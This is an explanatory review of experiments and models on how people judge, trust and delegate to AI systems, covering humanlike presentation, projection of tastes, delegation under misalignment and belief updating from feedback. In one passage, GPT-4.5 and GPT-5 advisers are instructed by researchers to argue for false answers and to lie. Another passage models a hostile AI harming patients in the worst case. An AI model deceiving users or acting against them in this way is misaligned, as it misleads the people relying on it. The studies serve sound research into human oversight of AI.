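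At the end of the experiment, participants decided who should solve ten easy and ten hard problems. The expected numbers of correct answers follow from the success rates:

| Choice | Easy problems | Hard problems | Total | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People for easy, AI for hard | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 | 0 |
| AI for everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 | 1.2 |
| People for everything | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 | 4.3 |
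| AI for easy, people for hard | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 5.5 |

These totals are calculated from the rates and are not participants' actual scores. In these totals, undertrust does more harm than overtrust. People are the alternative to the AI, so their success rate on each kind of problem is the threshold for relying on it. The AI is 12 percentage points below that threshold on easy problems and 43 points above it on hard ones, so never using it lowers the total more than three times as much as using it for everything.

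The comparison depends on the mix of easy and hard problems. With four easy problems for every hard one, using the AI for everything would become slightly more costly than not using it.

### Morgan and the black box

Dreyfuss and Raux expected people to project more when an AI seems more human, because in earlier psychology experiments people treated machines more like people when the machines had names, voices or other human traits. If they were right, making an AI seem more human should lead more people to use it for everything.

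In August 2024, Dreyfuss and Raux recruited adults online and showed them the same AI in one of two ways. Some saw "Morgan", which had a humanlike logo and typed out its answers as they watched. The instructions used the active voice to describe what Morgan did. Others saw "the black box", which the instructions described in the passive voice with no reference to anything human. Morgan is the more realistic of the two because it was modelled on how companies present ChatGPT and Claude.

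Participants then worked through sixty school mathematics problems in random order. A blue border marked thirty of them as grade-school level, and a green border marked the other thirty as high-school level. For each problem, participants chose either a random person or the AI to solve it, saw whether their choice got it right, and earned three cents if it did. They didn't see how the one they hadn't chosen would have done. Afterwards they made the final decision about ten problems of each colour, which could earn them up to two dollars.

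Of the 117 participants, 59 saw one presentation and 58 saw the other. In the Morgan group, 34% (about 20 people) chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% (about 9) in the black box group. The best choice was to use the AI only for the hard problems, and 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black box group chose this. Both differences were statistically significant, the second only narrowly.

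More than half of the Morgan group therefore made a choice that the theorem rules out for anyone who projects fully. Dreyfuss and Raux allow for this by treating a group as a mixture of people who project and people who don't. On that reading, changing the presentation changed the share of people who project.

The difference in full adoption also had only a small effect on the number of correct answers. A person who chooses the AI for everything loses 1.2 correct answers out of twenty, so reducing full adoption by 19 percentage points adds only about 0.2 correct answers per person on average. In each group, about one person in nine chose people for everything or the AI for easy problems only, and each of them lost at least 4.3 answers. In the Morgan group, these people together probably lost as many answers as the much larger number who used the AI for everything.

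### What the participants had learned

Morgan also made people more optimistic at the start. Before the sixty problems, the Morgan group expected the AI to solve 89% of the easy ones and 79% of the hard ones, while the black-box group expected 75% and 63%. The gap in full adoption stayed at about 20 percentage points after Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for these first estimates, so early optimism alone doesn't seem to explain it.

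The estimates after all sixty problems are harder to square with projection:

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| AI's true success rate | 66% | 66% |
| Estimate for Morgan | 71% | 70% |
| Estimate for the black box | 61% | 65% |
| People's true success rate | 78% | 23% |
| Estimate for people, Morgan group | 72% | 48% |
| Estimate for people, black-box group | 69% | 42% |

On average, people no longer expected the AI to do worse on hard problems. Experience had removed most of that error, though some individuals may still have projected. But the Morgan group thought the AI and people were almost equally good at easy problems, so they had little reason to choose one over the other. The black-box group thought people were clearly better at them.

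On easy problems, the black-box group underestimated the AI's performance by about five points and the Morgan group overestimated it by about five, so the black-box group was no more accurate. Underestimating the AI happened to favour the right decision, so the black box may have improved choices partly by making people more pessimistic.

Both groups greatly overestimated people on hard problems, partly because they saw few people attempt them. They gave more than two-thirds of the hard problems to the AI, so on average they saw at most eight or nine human attempts. The mistake did no harm, because the AI still seemed better.

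Sixty results can be too few to show whether people or the AI do better on easy problems. The Morgan group gave the AI about 14 of the 30 easy problems, which left about 16 results from people for comparison. In samples that small, a true difference of 12 percentage points can easily be hidden by chance. By a rough calculation, someone with no preconceptions who compared the two records would find the AI ahead about one time in five. Some people would therefore have used the AI for everything even without a wrong model of it. Chance affects both groups, so it is a poor explanation for the gap between them, but it does mean that experience could still correct some of the 34%.

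### The first sample

Dreyfuss and Raux had already run the experiment on a larger sample, with 150 people who saw Morgan and 159 who saw the black box. The procedure was the same, except that they did not tell participants which problems were grade-school and which were high-school level. Again, fewer people used the black box for everything, but here it did not increase the share who made the best choice.

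Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this result to many participants misjudging which problems were harder for people. Participants saw examples of both colours but didn't solve any, and a significant share thought that people did better on the green problems, which were the hard ones. When Dreyfuss and Raux assessed choices against each participant's own view of the difficulty, the black box did improve decisions. They had not planned this analysis, and they added the grade labels for the second sample to test their explanation.

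The reduction in full adoption is the more reliable result because it appeared in both samples. The evidence for better decisions comes from 117 people who saw labels telling them where people struggle. A neutral presentation may stop someone from assuming that an AI is good at everything, but they still need to know which tasks people do better than it does.

Without that knowledge, reducing over-reliance might even lead to fewer correct answers. If fewer participants use the AI for everything and no more of them make the best choice, more must be choosing people for everything or the AI for easy problems only. At the rates in the main experiment, those choices yield 10.1 and 8.9 correct answers respectively, compared with 13.2 from using the AI for everything.

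A short description of where an AI does well and badly may therefore help more than a new name or logo. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that such simple disclaimers could make users' beliefs more accurate. They did not test this, though the grade labels did something similar for the human side of the comparison.

Comparing individuals in the first sample also gives more direct evidence that Morgan encouraged projection. Among those who saw Morgan, people who rated the AI 10 points higher on easy problems after all sixty results also rated it about 2.6 points higher on hard ones. Among those who saw the black box, the figure was 0.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This fits the idea that a humanlike presentation encourages people to think of an AI as having one general level of ability. However, given the margins of error, the difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

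### Machines, tools and companions

People also form ideas about AI from what they hear elsewhere. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested this with three videos, each under five minutes long. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. All three videos had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and short account of how the models learn from data.

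In the first study, 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or no video. They rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. Those who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos did not change these ratings, but they affected other attitudes, such as trust in what the models produce.

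Nine months later, a second study with 604 people found the same pattern and also measured reliance on a language model. Participants looked for factual information using the model's answers, some of which contradicted themselves. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on those answers. This is probably an improvement, because an answer that contradicts itself must be partly wrong.

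These results support part of Dreyfuss and Raux's argument, because they show that a few minutes of humanlike description can change what people believe about an AI, even one they may already have used. But Chen and colleagues asked about mental capacities, not which tasks people expected the models to fail, so their studies don't show that the companion video made anyone project more. The effect on contradictory answers also came from the machine video, which left beliefs about mental capacities unchanged. So people may become more careful with an AI's answers without first coming to see it as less human.

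## Letting an AI make personal economic choices

In the experiments with school mathematics, each question had the same right answer for everyone. But for many decisions that people might hand to an AI agent, such as how much of a bonus to give to charity or how much of their savings to risk, the right answer depends on what the person wants. An agent may have complete information about a charity and still give it more than its user would have.

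In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, the economists He, Shorrer and Xia studied what people expect an AI to choose for them. People mistakenly expected it to choose much as people in general do, and as they would themselves. Both errors can make people delegate too much, so an AI whose choices move closer to what people want can leave its users worse off.

### Two errors about what an AI will choose

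Suppose people who can share 100 tokens with a stranger give away 27 on average, and an AI choosing for a user gives away 49. Bias here means only the difference between the AI's choice and the average person's, which is 22 tokens in this problem. Its size and direction can vary between problems.

Two numbers describe how a user misjudges the AI:

- *r* is the share of the bias that the user foresees. A user with an *r* of 0 expects the AI to choose as the average person would.
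- *ρ* (rho) is how far users project their own tastes onto the AI. A user with a *ρ* of 1 expects the AI to differ from the average person exactly as they do themselves.

The user's prediction is then

average person's choice + *r* × bias + *ρ* × (user's own choice − average person's choice).

A user who would give away only 10 tokens, and who has an *r* of 0.2 and a *ρ* of 0.35, predicts that the AI will give 27 + 4.4 − 6, or about 25 tokens. The AI will actually give 49. A user with correct beliefs has an *r* of 1 and a *ρ* of 0, because the AI in this model makes the same choice for everyone.

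He, Shorrer and Xia call the first error anthropomorphic projection and the second self-projection. Both are errors about what an AI will choose, whereas people who assume a task is as hard for an AI as for a human misjudge what it can do.

### Whether to delegate

Consider a donor whose ideal gift depends on how effective a charity is and on how generous the donor is. Donors know how generous they are but not how effective this particular charity is. They have three options:

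- make a default gift, the amount they would give to a typical charity;
- pay a cost *c*, in time and attention, to learn about this charity and then give the ideal amount;
- delegate to an AI, which knows about the charity but may not give what the donor would want.

The loss from a wrong gift is the square of its distance from the ideal one. The default gift therefore loses *σ*² on average, where *σ*² is the variance in how much different charities deserve. Let *b* be the AI's bias and *θ* the distance between the donor's tastes and the average person's. If the bias averages zero across charities, delegating really loses E[*b*²] + *θ*², where E means the average over charities. The donor expects it to lose less, and delegates when

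*r*²E[*b*²] + (1 − *ρ*)²*θ*² < the smaller of *σ*² and *c*.

A donor with correct beliefs follows the same rule with *r* = 1 and *ρ* = 0. Both errors make the left-hand side smaller, so in this model they can cause over-reliance but never under-reliance. Because the bias is squared, an AI that gives too much to one charity does not make up for it by giving too little to another.

Learning may also leave the donor unsure. The remaining uncertainty is a further drawback of learning, so it makes delegation more attractive. Someone who still can't understand a pension brochure after an evening of reading may do better by letting a biased AI choose.

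### How better alignment can do harm

Suppose the variance *σ*² is 1, *r* is 0.5, and everyone has the same tastes, so only the AI's bias matters. The table shows two users as the AI improves. Learning the details would cost the first user 2 and the second user 0.5.

| AI's bias | Loss users expect from delegating | True loss from delegating | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.10 | 4.41 | Takes the default, loses 1 | Learns, loses 0.5 |
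| 1.9 | 0.90 | 3.61 | Delegates, loses 3.61 | Learns, loses 0.5 |
| 1.3 | 0.42 | 1.69 | Delegates, loses 1.69 | Delegates, loses 1.69 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | Delegates, loses 1 | Delegates, loses 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.36 | Delegates, loses 0.36 | Delegates, loses 0.36 |

When the bias is 2.1, users think it is 1.05 and expect to lose 1.10 by delegating. They would lose 1 with the default, so nobody delegates. When the bias falls to 1.9, users expect to lose 0.90 by delegating, and anyone whose cost of learning is higher than that delegates. Those who delegate actually lose 3.61, when they would have lost 1 with the default.

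The first user is better off than with the original AI only once the bias falls below 1. The second is unharmed while the bias stays above about 1.4, worse off when it is between about 1.4 and 0.7, and better off once it falls below about 0.7.

A better AI can't make a user with correct beliefs worse off. If they kept delegating in the same situations as before, it would improve the decisions they delegate and leave the rest unchanged. They would delegate more only if that made them better off. He, Shorrer and Xia point out that even an irrational user is safe from this harm as long as their rule for when to delegate stays fixed. All the harm comes from users delegating more in response to the improvement. An employer who sets in advance which decisions staff may give to an AI would prevent this harm, but would also prevent some useful delegation.

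### Why unusual tastes can protect people

Self-projection has a similar effect even when the AI chooses perfectly for the average person. Suppose the AI's bias is zero, *σ*² is still 1 and *ρ* is 0.4, which is close to what the experiment found. A donor whose tastes are 1.6 from the average expects to lose (0.6 × 1.6)², or 0.92, by delegating. If learning costs more than 0.92, the donor delegates and actually loses 1.6², or 2.56.

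A donor at 1.7 expects to lose 1.04 by delegating, so they never delegate and never lose more than 1. This donor has more unusual tastes but ends up better off, because the AI suits them so badly that they notice the mismatch despite projecting.

The advantage exists only around this cutoff of 1.67. If learning is expensive, people with nearly average tastes do better than either donor because the AI's choices suit them. With correct beliefs, nobody further than 1 from the average would delegate. If tastes followed a normal distribution with a variance of 1, about 22% of people would be between 1 and 1.67 from the average. Self-projection can lead these people to delegate when they never should.

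### What people expected GPT-4o to choose

In January 2025, He, Shorrer and Xia recruited 300 people in the United States for an online experiment. Participants first made nine choices for small amounts of real money. They then predicted what an AI chatbot had chosen for a human user in the same nine problems and one new one. They saw the chatbot's instructions, which described the user as busy but gave no information about the user's tastes.

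The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. Participants earned 10 cents for each prediction within 10% of GPT-4o's average choice. They got no feedback until the experiment was over.

| Problem | People's average choice | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice | *r* | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet part of 100 tokens, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
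| Bet part of 200 tokens, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Tokens in 60 days that are worth as much as 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Give away part of 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Give away part of 300 tokens | 80 | 90 | 143 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Give away part of 100 tokens, doubled for the recipient | 29 | 33 | 64 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
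| Give away part of 100 tokens, halved for the recipient | 28 | 30 | 39 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Guess two-thirds of everyone's average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Give away part of 200 tokens (prediction only) | – | 62 | 96 | – | – |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by not cooperating, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does.

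In all nine problems that people also faced themselves, the average prediction was much closer to people's average choice than to GPT-4o's. The estimates of *r* range from 0.08 to 0.20. In the delegation example, a user with an *r* of 0.15 would sometimes delegate to an AI with a bias of up to 6.7, even though an AI with a bias above 1 is never worth using. But nobody in the experiment had to delegate, so the results don't show how often people would make this mistake.

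One of these estimates, the *r* of 0.15 for the first bet, overstates how well participants predicted the AI's choice. The researchers calculate *r* by dividing the average prediction's distance from people's choice by the sum of its distances from people's choice and from GPT-4o's. This ignores direction. Participants thought the AI would bet slightly more than people did, but it bet far less.

The two bets also show why a general impression of an AI's tastes may not help. GPT-4o bet 12% of its tokens on the first, which gains 5% on average, and 62% on the second, which gains 25% on average. People bet 32% and 46%, so GPT-4o may have responded more strongly to the odds than people did. Someone who saw only the first bet and decided that GPT-4o was cautious would have been wrong about the second.

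It isn't always bad for the user when an AI chooses differently from the average person, either. In the guessing game, the winning number would have been about 34, which is closer to GPT-4o's 24 than to people's 51. A user who wanted to win and expected the AI to guess as people do might have relied on it too little.

### Projecting one's own tastes

Self-projection appeared in every problem. A participant who gave away 10 more of the 100 tokens than another expected the AI to give about 3.5 more. Participants who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma predicted a cooperation rate 15 percentage points higher than those who didn't. Careless answers weaken such links. Correcting for them raised the estimates of *ρ* for the betting and giving problems to between 0.41 and 0.55.

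The researchers added a tenth problem that no participant had faced, to test whether people were just repeating their earlier answers. People who had given away 10 more tokens out of 100 expected the AI to give away 8.5 more out of 200. Choices in the giving problems explained 10% to 18% of the variation in these predictions, while choices in the betting problems explained less than 4%. People therefore seem to project a trait, such as generosity, onto the AI as well as particular answers.

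Some self-projection may be reasonable, because language models learn from what people write and a person's own choice is some evidence of what people choose. Someone who reasons this way would correct their belief after seeing enough of the AI's choices, but someone who can't imagine an AI with tastes unlike their own would not. The experiment gave participants no feedback, so it can't distinguish between the two.

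Experience with AI made no clear difference. People who used AI at least two days a week predicted GPT-4o's choices about as accurately as everyone else. They projected slightly less, by 0.06, but this could be chance. The data are also compatible with a reduction of up to 0.16, which would be substantial next to a typical *ρ* of 0.4.

This is weak evidence that experience can't help, since people don't learn how a chatbot would divide 100 tokens by using it to write emails. The 33 participants who copied text from the experiment's web page made errors about 15% smaller. Some of them may have pasted the problems into a chatbot, which would have shown them what it chooses.

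In September 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the average choice of other people instead of an AI's. These participants projected their own tastes about as strongly as those who had predicted the AI's choices. On average across the problems, *ρ* for the AI was 87% of *ρ* for other people. But the new participants' average predictions were much more accurate. They expected others to give away 24 of 100 tokens, and the actual average was 20.

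Under the model, both results can be true. When people predict each other's choices, generous people guess too high and selfish people too low, and these errors largely cancel out in the average. They also cancel out in predictions about an AI, but the average prediction is then close to the average person's choice, which may be far from the AI's. The two groups of participants differed in age and other respects, so the comparison is only approximate.

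### Deciding when alignment is uncertain

Unlike the user with correct beliefs in this model, real users don't know exactly how biased the AI is, so they need a way to decide under uncertainty. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes being willing to delegate every possible decision from being willing to delegate one kind.

Letting an AI agent make any possible decision requires almost perfect alignment. A rational person would do so only if learning the agent's beliefs and values would lead them to share its preferences between any two options. The proof of this assumes that the person and the agent are both ideally rational and that the range of possible decisions is wide.

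Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. The person estimates how much they would lose, by their own values, from their own mistakes and from the agent's over the decisions likely to come up, and delegates if the agent's total is lower. Suppose a saver gets 100 investment offers. On her own she would misjudge 20 of them and lose $50 each time, or $1,000 in all. A better-informed agent that is too cautious for her taste would misjudge 12 and lose her $600, so she should delegate despite its caution.

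Herrmann and colleagues add that an agent may face different decisions from the ones its user would have faced. It might find better offers than the saver could, or enter risky automated negotiations that she would never have started. She should then compare the total gains and losses from delegating with those from deciding herself. This comparison doesn't correct a wrong belief about the agent, so if she underestimates its bias, she will also underestimate the losses from its mistakes and delegate too often.

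When a person can't put any probability on an AI being aligned, Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, suggest weighing the best case against the worst. In their model, someone must decide which patients receive a treatment that helps some and harms others. An AI that selects the patients may be wholly on that person's side or wholly against them.

Suppose a treatment would benefit 400 of 900 patients, and each patient helped counts as +1 and each patient harmed as −1. If the AI has unlimited data and must choose 400 patients, the result could be anywhere from +400 to −400. A person who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 values the AI's choice at −100, so they would rather treat nobody.

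They can do better by restricting the AI's data so that it can't single out patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting, and letting it choose only 150. The best case is now +150. In the worst case, the treatment helps 50 patients and harms 100, which gives −50. The weighted value is +25, so using the AI is now worthwhile. Limiting the number of patients would not have been enough by itself, because with unlimited data, raising the limit improves the best case and worsens the worst case by the same amount.

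Fudenberg and Liang show that when there are several groups of patients, one should rely on the AI first in groups where the decision without it is a close call. The minimum chance of benefit can't be higher than the group's average. If only one patient in ten in a group would benefit, even the strictest limit on data allows a hostile AI to choose patients so that the treatment harms nine in ten of them.

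Someone torn between two savings accounts likewise has more reason to let an agent choose than someone with a strong case for one. But this model assumes that a misaligned AI always does as much damage as it can, which is far worse than giving away too many tokens. The approach is therefore more useful for high-stakes decisions than for everyday ones.

### Personalised agents

GPT-4o had no information about its user's tastes, but an agent with access to someone's messages and past purchases could adapt to that person's tastes. For such an agent, *θ* in the delegation model stands for whatever part of the user's tastes the agent still does not account for.

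Partial personalisation can do harm in the same way as partial alignment. Suppose a donor's tastes differ from the average by 2 and *ρ* is 0.4. Without personalisation, the donor expects to lose 1.44 by delegating, so they keep the default, for a loss of 1. If the agent learns enough to close a fifth of the gap, the donor expects to lose 0.92 by delegating. Unless learning about the charity costs less than 0.92, the donor now delegates and actually loses 2.56.

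Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well an AI can predict people's choices from information about them. In early 2026, they had 267 US adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent and then choose between 13 new pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices correctly 65% of the time with no information about the person, 71% with the written instructions and 74% with the earlier choices. A standard economic model fitted to the earlier choices reached 75%, so the remaining errors may come more from people's inconsistency than from the AI.

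Personalisation made the agent more accurate, but participants also had to decide whether it should use their instructions or their past choices. Among those for whom one worked better than the other, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance. Most chose the one they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the mistakes came mainly from wrong beliefs about which would work better.

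### Newer models

The estimates of *r* apply to GPT-4o. Newer models may be closer to what people expect, as some models of the same period already were on some problems. He, Shorrer and Xia also gave their problems to three other models, and the choices varied too much for any single belief about what "AI" would do to be right for all four. GPT-4o mini gave away 31 of 100 tokens, almost exactly what participants had predicted for an unnamed chatbot, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave away 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave away none.

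More recent models still differ in this way. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. All twelve were risk-averse, but the strength of their aversion varied almost fourfold. Their estimates imply that a small model from Alibaba would prefer an 8% return with a standard deviation of 20% to a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, while one from Mistral would prefer the 5% return. A user who switched models could therefore end up with a different portfolio even if their own preferences hadn't changed.

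Developers can change these preferences. Buchanan and Foster retrained one model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices matched the target closely. Such retraining could remove much of an AI's bias, but He, Shorrer and Xia expect self-projection to persist however good the models become. People with different tastes who each expect the same AI to share their own can't all be right.

In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose measuring AI models' economic preferences with games like these, then governing them through disclosure and certification. Published results could correct both errors, because every user would see the same figures for what a model chooses.

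Such certificates would be less useful if a model's choices depend heavily on how the options are presented. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a third investment, worse than one of the other two in both risk and return, changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two, which could tip a close decision. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), shopping agents built on 17 models responded strongly to ratings, prices, product order and nudges. A certificate based on plain choices between lotteries might therefore be a poor guide to what an agent would buy from a web page designed to sell.

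## Learning from an assistant's record, with and without feedback

The people who predicted GPT-4o's choices got no feedback, but two research groups have since given people an assistant's record to learn from. In one group's work, people saw whether each answer was right, and their stated beliefs moved slowly towards the truth. The other group showed this to only some people, and only they came to rely less on an adviser that was always wrong.

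### One assistant, three levels of accuracy

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 US adults work with a simulated AI assistant to judge whether sentences were grammatical, plan one-day trips and answer general-knowledge questions about photographs. Each participant got ten questions of each kind, and the order of the tasks varied between participants. The researchers wrote the assistant's answers in advance so that it got 30% of the grammar questions right, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the image questions.

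For each question, participants either let the assistant answer or answered themselves. They then saw the correct answer next to the assistant's and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next question right. Few people in ordinary life get feedback that is immediate, always correct and given after every question.

The researchers compared these estimates with a Beta-Binomial model, a standard form of Bayesian updating for learning a success rate. It treats a person's prior as if it came from a number of imagined earlier results. If the prior is *p*₀ and has the weight of *S* imagined results, then after *c* successes and *f* failures the person should believe that the success rate is

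(*Sp*₀ + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*).

Suppose someone starts at 70% with a weight of 10, as if they had seen seven successes and three failures. One success should take them to 8/11, or about 73%, and one failure to 7/11, or about 64%. After ten grammar questions, of which the assistant gets three right, they should be at 10/20, or 50%. Even a perfect Bayesian would still be 20 points too optimistic, because the ten real results count only as much as the ten imagined ones.

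People differ in how firmly they hold their first estimate, so before each task Biswas and colleagues asked participants what they would believe if the assistant's next answer were right, and what if it were wrong. They calculated the weight of the first estimate from the gap between the two replies. A gap of 9 points, such as 73% and 64%, implies a weight of 10, and a wider gap implies a lower weight. The benchmark is therefore based on how people expected to react. Some replies made no sense, such as expecting to think better of the assistant after a mistake. The researchers handled these in several ways and got similar results each time.

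On average, people's estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have under the model. The person in the example would end the grammar task believing that the assistant succeeds about 60% of the time, when the model's estimate is 50% and the true rate is 30%. If they can get 55% right by themselves, they will keep using the assistant and get 25 fewer correct answers in every hundred than they would alone. The assistant does worse than random guessing, which would get about 50% right because each sentence is either grammatical or not.

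Participants did act on their beliefs. By the study's estimates, a person whose belief in the assistant was 40 points higher had about twice the odds of letting it answer. People who were more confident in their own ability used the assistant less, which is consistent with the reliance threshold.

Slow updating differs from a misspecified prior because someone who always moves part of the way towards the evidence eventually reaches the truth. But in the grammar example, a Bayesian would need about 70 results to come within five points of the truth, and someone who moved half as far each time would need about 650. By then, the developer would probably have replaced the assistant. Ten questions per task are too few to show whether real people would keep updating at half speed for that long.

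### Carrying a belief into the next task

Participants' first estimate of the assistant in a new task depended partly on their final estimate in the previous one. For every 10 points higher they rated the assistant at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

The office manager, who assumed that her agent was equally good at everything, would have carried over all 10. Biswas and colleagues treat carrying over nothing as the rational standard, since the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, because a person who has just watched an assistant get seven out of ten grammar questions wrong has some reason to doubt its travel plans, unless they know that the two abilities are unconnected. How much to carry over depends on how closely an AI's abilities are related, and people tend to overestimate this, as Kelly and colleagues found with trivia questions.

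Some of the link may also come from personality. People who are optimistic about AI will give high estimates at the end of one task and at the start of the next, even if they carry nothing over. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the carry-over fell from 3 or 4 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. But this comparison has just two changes of task per person, and it tends to underestimate carry-over because a high first estimate in the second task also raises the estimate at its end.

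The random order of the tasks provides a better test because it rules out personality as an explanation. People who came straight from the image questions, where the assistant was right 90% of the time, began the next task with estimates about 5 points higher than people who came from grammar, where it was right 30% of the time. People's beliefs had taken in only part of that 60-point difference in accuracy by the time they changed tasks, which helps explain why the gap in their estimates was so small.

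### Estimates that did not move

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, August 2026), a reanalysis of the data by the same researchers, reports that people mostly left their estimate alone and occasionally moved it by about the right amount. Of all the estimates, 67.3% were exactly the same as the one before. The slope, meaning how far people moved for each point they should have moved under the Bayesian model, was 0.949 among the estimates that changed and 0.494 among all estimates. The half-speed average therefore reflects a mix of unchanged estimates and nearly full updates, rather than a weak response to each result.

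The estimates that changed are not a fair sample, because they were more likely to follow a surprising result, so they don't show that people are nearly perfect Bayesians whenever they pay attention. A belief can also change while the reported estimate stays the same. Suppose the person who starts at 70% only answers in multiples of ten. After a success, their belief rises to 73% but they still report 70%. After a failure, it falls to 64% and they report 60%, which overstates the change in their belief. Rounding alone can therefore produce many estimates that don't move and a few that move too far. Boredom could do the same, since participants had to give thirty estimates.

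Some people never changed their estimate during a task, or even during all three. Those who never changed it at all had an average error of 29.5 percentage points throughout. Everyone else's average error fell from 30.5 to 21.1 points, a reduction of less than a third, even though they received immediate and perfect feedback on ten results per task. The feedback was about equally surprising to both groups, so people who kept their first estimate had just as much reason to revise it.

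### An adviser that is always wrong

People who use an AI at work often don't find out whether its answers were correct. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test what difference this makes.

Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. Every question had two options and a definite answer that many people get wrong. One was whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). Another was whether the chance that two people in a room of 23 share a birthday is above 50% (it is). In the first two experiments, people got 49% right, no better than guessing.

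They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. Jones and colleagues told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers measured how many people gave in.

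The first three experiments had 123, 128 and 420 participants, all psychology students at one US university. In the fourth, 263 US adults recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. The table shows the share of people who adopted the AI adviser's answer in the last conversation.

| Experiment | Last question | Feedback after each conversation | Adviser right so far | Half right so far | Wrong so far |
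|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person unsure, advice true half the time | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Person unsure, advice true half the time | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Person sure and correct, advice false | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Person sure and correct, advice false | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Person sure, advice true half the time | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

People who received feedback relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong every time, but without feedback the adviser's record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, people without feedback relied more on the always-wrong adviser than on the always-right one (48% versus 38%), but that gap could easily be due to chance. This experiment is the strongest evidence that feedback caused the difference, because the researchers randomly assigned people to receive it or not.

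In the first experiment, 61% of people still followed the adviser's answer after it had been wrong four times out of four. On a question with two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the other answer, but most did not. Their confidence in their own answer to the last question was low, averaging 21%, and the adviser could argue its case. In the third experiment, some participants saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. Among those given feedback, 6% of the people who saw hints followed a source that had always been wrong, compared with 21% of those who talked to it. Jones and colleagues suggest that fluent arguments may distract people from a poor record.

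The third experiment also shows how feedback can mislead. Everyone began with the right answer to the last question, and the researchers had arranged for both advisers to be wrong on it, so following either was a mistake. People who got feedback had learned their adviser's record. Fewer of them followed the adviser that had always been wrong (21%, against 48% without feedback), but more followed the one that had always been right (67% against 38%). Averaged equally over the two advisers, 44% were misled with feedback and 43% without.

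People who followed the always-right adviser arguably made a reasonable choice but had bad luck. They had seen it answer all four questions correctly, including two that they had confidently answered wrong themselves. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy throughout these experiments. When people said they were at least 90% sure of an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time.

### Why people did not notice without feedback

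People without feedback could partly tell good advice from bad. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they gave in 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% of the time if it was not. Yet they later relied on the adviser that had made false claims as much as on one that had always been right. In the second experiment, people also rated the always-wrong adviser as having made more errors than the always-right one (4 versus 3 on a scale from 1 to 7), but they followed both equally.

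Jones and colleagues think people may have been sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. When two people disagree and neither can look up the answer, each has only a weak reason to think less of the other.

The design may have made learning without feedback harder than it usually is. Every adviser, whatever its record, agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice in the first four conversations, so anyone who judged advisers by how often they agreed would have learned nothing. In an earlier study by Pescetelli and Yeung, which Jones and colleagues discuss, people could tell good advisers from bad without feedback, apparently because they came to trust those who confidently agreed with them. This works for people who are usually right about the subject, but not for those who consult an AI because they don't know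 the answer.

In the first experiment, people with the always-wrong adviser could see from feedback that it was wrong, but not why. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, although the adviser was following instructions to mislead them. The cause matters because a person can double-check an adviser that makes mistakes but should stop consulting one that is working against them.

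These participants earned nothing for correct answers and had only five short conversations. People with money at stake, or with months of experience with an assistant, might learn more.

### Human advisers, and when the truth persuades better

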